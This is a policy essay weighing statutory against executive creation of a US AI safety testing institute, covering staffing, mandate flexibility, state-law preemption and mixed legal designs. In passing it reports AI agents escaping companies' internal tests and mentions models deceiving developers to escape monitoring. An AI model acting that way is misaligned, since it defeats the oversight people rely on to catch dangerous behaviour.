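The Trump administration seriously damaged several statutory bodies in 2025, so a statute would be worth little if its only use were to stop a hostile president. But the usual case for putting an AI safety body into law depends at least as much on a statute's effects in ordinary times, when specialists decide whether to work for the body and companies decide whether to cooperate with it.

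### The case for legislation

Legislators, trade associations and research groups each make part of this case. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Finding out whether AI models are dangerous takes years of continuous work.
2. Specialists and companies invest in that work only if they expect the body doing it to last.
3. A law makes them expect this.
4. Therefore, the legislature should put the body into law.

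The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, linked permanence to staffing when it advised Congress to authorize and fund the US institute to "attract top talent" and make it a long-term institution (quoted in Beard, 2025). In October 2024, ITI, a technology trade association, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to congressional leaders with more than 60 other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their letter said authorization would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role in AI safety (ITI and ARI, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* had already promoted a call for a "permanent" institute that summer.

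The work does take years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of the US institute's tasks, expects most of the institute's early technical effort to go into building tests, which can then run for many years before they need major updates. Another team could inherit the tests, but the skill of interpreting them would be harder to pass on. Evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model failed a question or the question was flawed. The work therefore requires keeping a group of experienced people, whatever their office is called.

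It is less clear that such people will only join a permanent body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the institute should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. A researcher who plans to spend two years in government may care more about pay and interesting models than about the institute's long-term prospects. The British institute has recruited many specialists without a statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that even the American institute has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

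Transformer also reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the institute's head, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. A candidate from a leading AI company would worry far more about such a removal than about the lack of a statute, and a law that still let the executive dismiss the director would not reassure them.

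Companies do not need much assurance that the institute will last before they let it test their models, since each test takes weeks and developers signed agreements with the institute before it was a year old. They would need more assurance for larger investments, such as building secure systems that let government testers work inside their networks.

A law would probably raise job candidates' expectations that the institute will last, but by less than the law's supporters suggest. Statutory agencies in the United States have tended to last longer, which might reassure candidates, but USAID was dismantled in 2025 despite its statutory footing. The signatories of the 2024 letter were right to worry about NIST's role, because Congress passed nothing and Lutnick changed the institute's mission less than eight months later. But a statute would have prevented that change only if it had defined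 the mission narrowly, and a narrow definition is harder to pass.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no easier measure would work as well, and more money might. The Institute for Progress puts the institute's funding at about $15 million a year, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the institute needs $84 million to do everything the White House's AI Action Plan recommends for it. NIST's managers have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, so they could move towards that figure without a new law. A specialist would find a well-funded team more convincing than a statute without funding. But the next Secretary could take the money away, whereas a law would at least make a successor ask Congress before closing the institute.

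### The case for executive creation

The opposite case also has four steps:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures act.
2. A mandate written early may commit the body to the wrong risks.
3. Developers share unreleased models with people they trust, and a law could damage that trust.
4. A body without a statute can adapt, so the executive should create it and keep control of its mandate.

Few people make this whole argument about a testing institute, but parts of it are common in debates over AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch approach instead of a new standalone regulator, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Concern about slow legislation is also found among people who support it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verification of AI, was praising a bill when he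 said that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with", as quoted in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan's office. He favours a law that lets private verifiers update the tests.

Legislatures are slow, as the stalled Senate talks on AI safety and Canada's failed proposal for a commissioner show. This is a strong reason to let a body start work before it has a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave an existing body without one, because its evaluators can keep working while Congress debates. The NIST Act has also supported work on many technologies that its drafters did not foresee.

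There is better evidence for the worry that a statute would focus on the wrong risks. In October 2024 the industry letter called for an institute focused on research and testing models before deployment. In September 2026, after agents had escaped from companies' internal tests, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Americans for Responsible Innovation led both letters. If Congress had turned the first letter into a detailed mandate, the institute might have had a duty to check finished products but no clear duty to examine how developers used them before release.

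Similarly, CNAS (2026) finds that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats with less legal risk, has not kept pace with attacks that use AI. Congress can make a statute less likely to become outdated by describing the body's purpose broadly and letting its staff decide which risks to cover. An executive mandate can also name the wrong risks, but a minister who notices the mistake can correct it quickly.

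The argument from trust is mistaken because a statute need not give the institute power over companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Congress to put the institute into law, so they evidently did not expect a statute to damage their relationship with it. They were endorsing a tester that could not give them orders, and they might have felt differently about a regulator. Industry did, however, object to the audits in the Great American AI Act. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the audits could expose trade secrets.

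Executive control can also damage developers' trust. According to Transformer, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days after the institute had apparently tested one of them. The tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which the Commerce Department formally made after a struggle among the president's advisers. Still, a developer could reasonably hesitate to give a model to an office in the department that issued the controls. A statute that limited how officials may use test results could make developers more willing to share their models.

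Flexibility has helped the American and British institutes. Both kept testing dangerous capabilities under new governments that disliked parts of their original remit, and a rigid mandate might have provoked a fight that neither would have won. But politicians can use that flexibility as much as evaluators can. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the American institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. That kind of change responds to politics rather than to a new risk, and the argument for flexibility includes no way to prevent political changes while still allowing those that respond to risk.

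The arguments for executive creation are therefore much better reasons to start a body that way than to leave its mandate entirely and permanently to the executive.

### A worse law

A statute could entrench a bad mandate, though its supporters usually assume a good one. A hostile majority could forbid evaluators to study certain harms, or require a political appointee to approve their reports. Because statutes are hard to repeal, such restrictions would last for years, whereas a new Secretary could withdraw a bad departmental instruction at once.

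People on both sides have reason to fear this, because each side expects the other to return to power. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* complains that the US institute has no statutory authorization. It accuses the Biden administration of imposing diversity programmes on similar bodies and warns that future administrations may try again. A safety group and the America First Policy Institute might both want a statute, but for opposite reasons, since the safety group might want bias testing included in the US institute's remit and the America First Policy Institute might want it excluded.

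A hostile majority can write a bad law whether or not a good one already exists, so leaving the institute out of law does not prevent one. But asking for a bill at a bad moment can be unwise, because supporters who start the process do not control how it ends. A statute is worth having if its mandate is better than what future Secretaries would choose on average, by enough to outweigh the disadvantage of being stuck with it. By that standard, a modest mandate that both parties support is safer than an ambitious one that passes by a few votes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* quotes the sponsors of the Great American AI Act making a similar point, that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties".

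### Trading a statute for state laws

Codification can also have a drawback if the same bill limits state regulation. The Great American AI Act would combine a statute for the institute with preemption, under which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects preemption to most affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover the most advanced models.

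Those laws already impose duties that the institute cannot, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The draft would replace them with similar federal duties, some stronger and some weaker. Large developers would need an independent audit every six months, but they would have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Unlike the state laws, the draft also does not count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

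Industry mostly wants federal preemption of state AI laws. Google asked the White House in 2025 to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reports. TechNet's *The Need for a National AI Standard* argues that a patchwork hurts start-ups most, because they cannot afford to comply with dozens of conflicting rules. The same year, OpenAI proposed sharing data voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. The offer suggests that voluntary access depends on what companies get in return as well as on trust.

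**State officials** from both parties object to federal preemption. In November 2025, a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI regulation (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). They warned that preemption could keep states from responding quickly to new risks (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). State legislators made the same complaint about the Great American AI Act in a June letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). If AI does move faster than legislatures, it makes little sense to stop fifty states from acting while they wait for Congress, the slowest legislature of all.

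Safety groups object to accepting preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a federal statute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" that turned a floor for AI rules into a ceiling. The groups behind the September letter want Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* accepts that parts of the draft are worth passing, but says Congress "should not have to buy them" with a ban on state regulation.

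Others became more willing to bargain in July, when the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also supported it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Without that condition, developers could spend months under neither set of rules.

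There is a reasonable argument for letting federal law preempt some state AI laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress has usually overridden state technology laws to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to restrain outlier states or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. The last reason applies well to frontier AI, because no state can match the federal government's knowledge of nuclear weapons or foreign hackers. But it holds only if the federal government has enough experts. An institute with $15 million a year cannot yet replace state enforcement, so Congress should build it up before overriding state laws.

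Codification alone would not justify preemption. States would lose binding duties on developers in exchange for some protection for an institute that developers may ignore. A package with strong federal duties is a closer call. A Senate draft in September went further still and would let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

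Trading away state AI laws for a statute may also make codification less likely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Transformer reports that preemption "all but killed" the Great American AI Act's chances in this Congress, whereas the separate bill on the institute alone passed its committee unanimously. The committee vote was an easy one, but it suggests that the institute's supporters can get a statute without giving up state laws.

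### Mixed designs

A legislature can combine parts of both approaches, fixing some things in law and leaving the rest to the executive.

| Design | What it protects best | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short statute with broad duties | The body's existence and its freedom to study new risks | A Secretary can neglect the duties that matter most |
| Mandatory publication | The independence of findings | Some developers may share less |
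| Fixed-term head | Continuity of leadership, if the president respects the term | A weak appointee may stay too long |
| Periodic review | A mandate that matches current risks | Uncertainty, if the law expires without renewal |
| Duties placed on the host agency | The mission, even if the unit closes | Little protection for the team, and the work is harder to move |

A statutory mandate can be short. The June text of the House Science Committee's (2026) bill, which covers only the institute, opens with three activities: measuring AI risks, helping government and outsiders share information about them, and ensuring American leadership in AI. A statute that stopped there would let the institute work on almost any new danger, but it would also let a Secretary assign most of the staff to American leadership and measure very little risk. One firm duty to test the most capable models would prevent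 the worst of this without listing every test.

Mandatory publication addresses the American institute's current silence. On 26 June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the institute to stop publishing its findings. Given the letter and Transformer's account, an order from above is a more likely explanation for the silence than a staff shortage, although neither source establishes the motive.

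Developers can publish findings themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed vulnerabilities found by the British institute, but none found by the American one, in the documents that accompany their models. This requires nothing from the government, but the developer decides what readers see. A legal duty to publish would be more reliable for models that anyone can download. It might discourage cooperation on unreleased models, so the law should allow a delay while the developer fixes a flaw.

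Since the *Slaughter* ruling, a fixed term might not be enough to save a director in Burns's position. Congress could instead strengthen the director's standing while in office. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a statute making the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with authority to submit threat assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing. Officials who rank between the director and the president would then find it harder to block a warning. But the closer relationship could also make the director more reluctant to publish something the president dislikes.

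Periodic review works best when the law continues if Congress does nothing. The 2015 cybersecurity act instead had an end date, and it expired in September 2025. Congress then kept reviving it for short periods. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) says this created "recurring uncertainty" for agencies and companies. Roll Call reports that political objections to the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency helped delay a long renewal. An unrelated dispute could similarly delay the renewal of an AI institute with a sunset clause.

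The Great American AI Act has a better way to keep definitions current. From 2028, the institute's director would advise Congress each year on whether to update the law's key terms. Congress could ignore the advice without causing the institute to close.

Placing duties on the host agency, as with NIST's existing AI duties, protects the work if a Secretary closes the unit, though the specialists might still leave. The duty could also tie the work to the wrong agency. Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Congress could address this risk by letting the Secretary transfer the duty, staff and money after notifying both houses.

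Another possibility is to move the evaluators partly outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre run by a private organization under a long-term agreement with the Commerce Department. Such a centre could pay and hire more freely than NIST, and because its staff would not be civil servants, a Secretary could not reassign them. But the department would still control the agreement and the money, so the centre would need its own right to publish.

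Some of these provisions are much stronger together. If NIST were required both to test the most capable models and to publish the results, and a Secretary closed the institute, anyone could see that results were missing when the next major model came out. Either duty alone would be easier to evade, by testing in secret or by publishing reports on models that hardly anyone uses.
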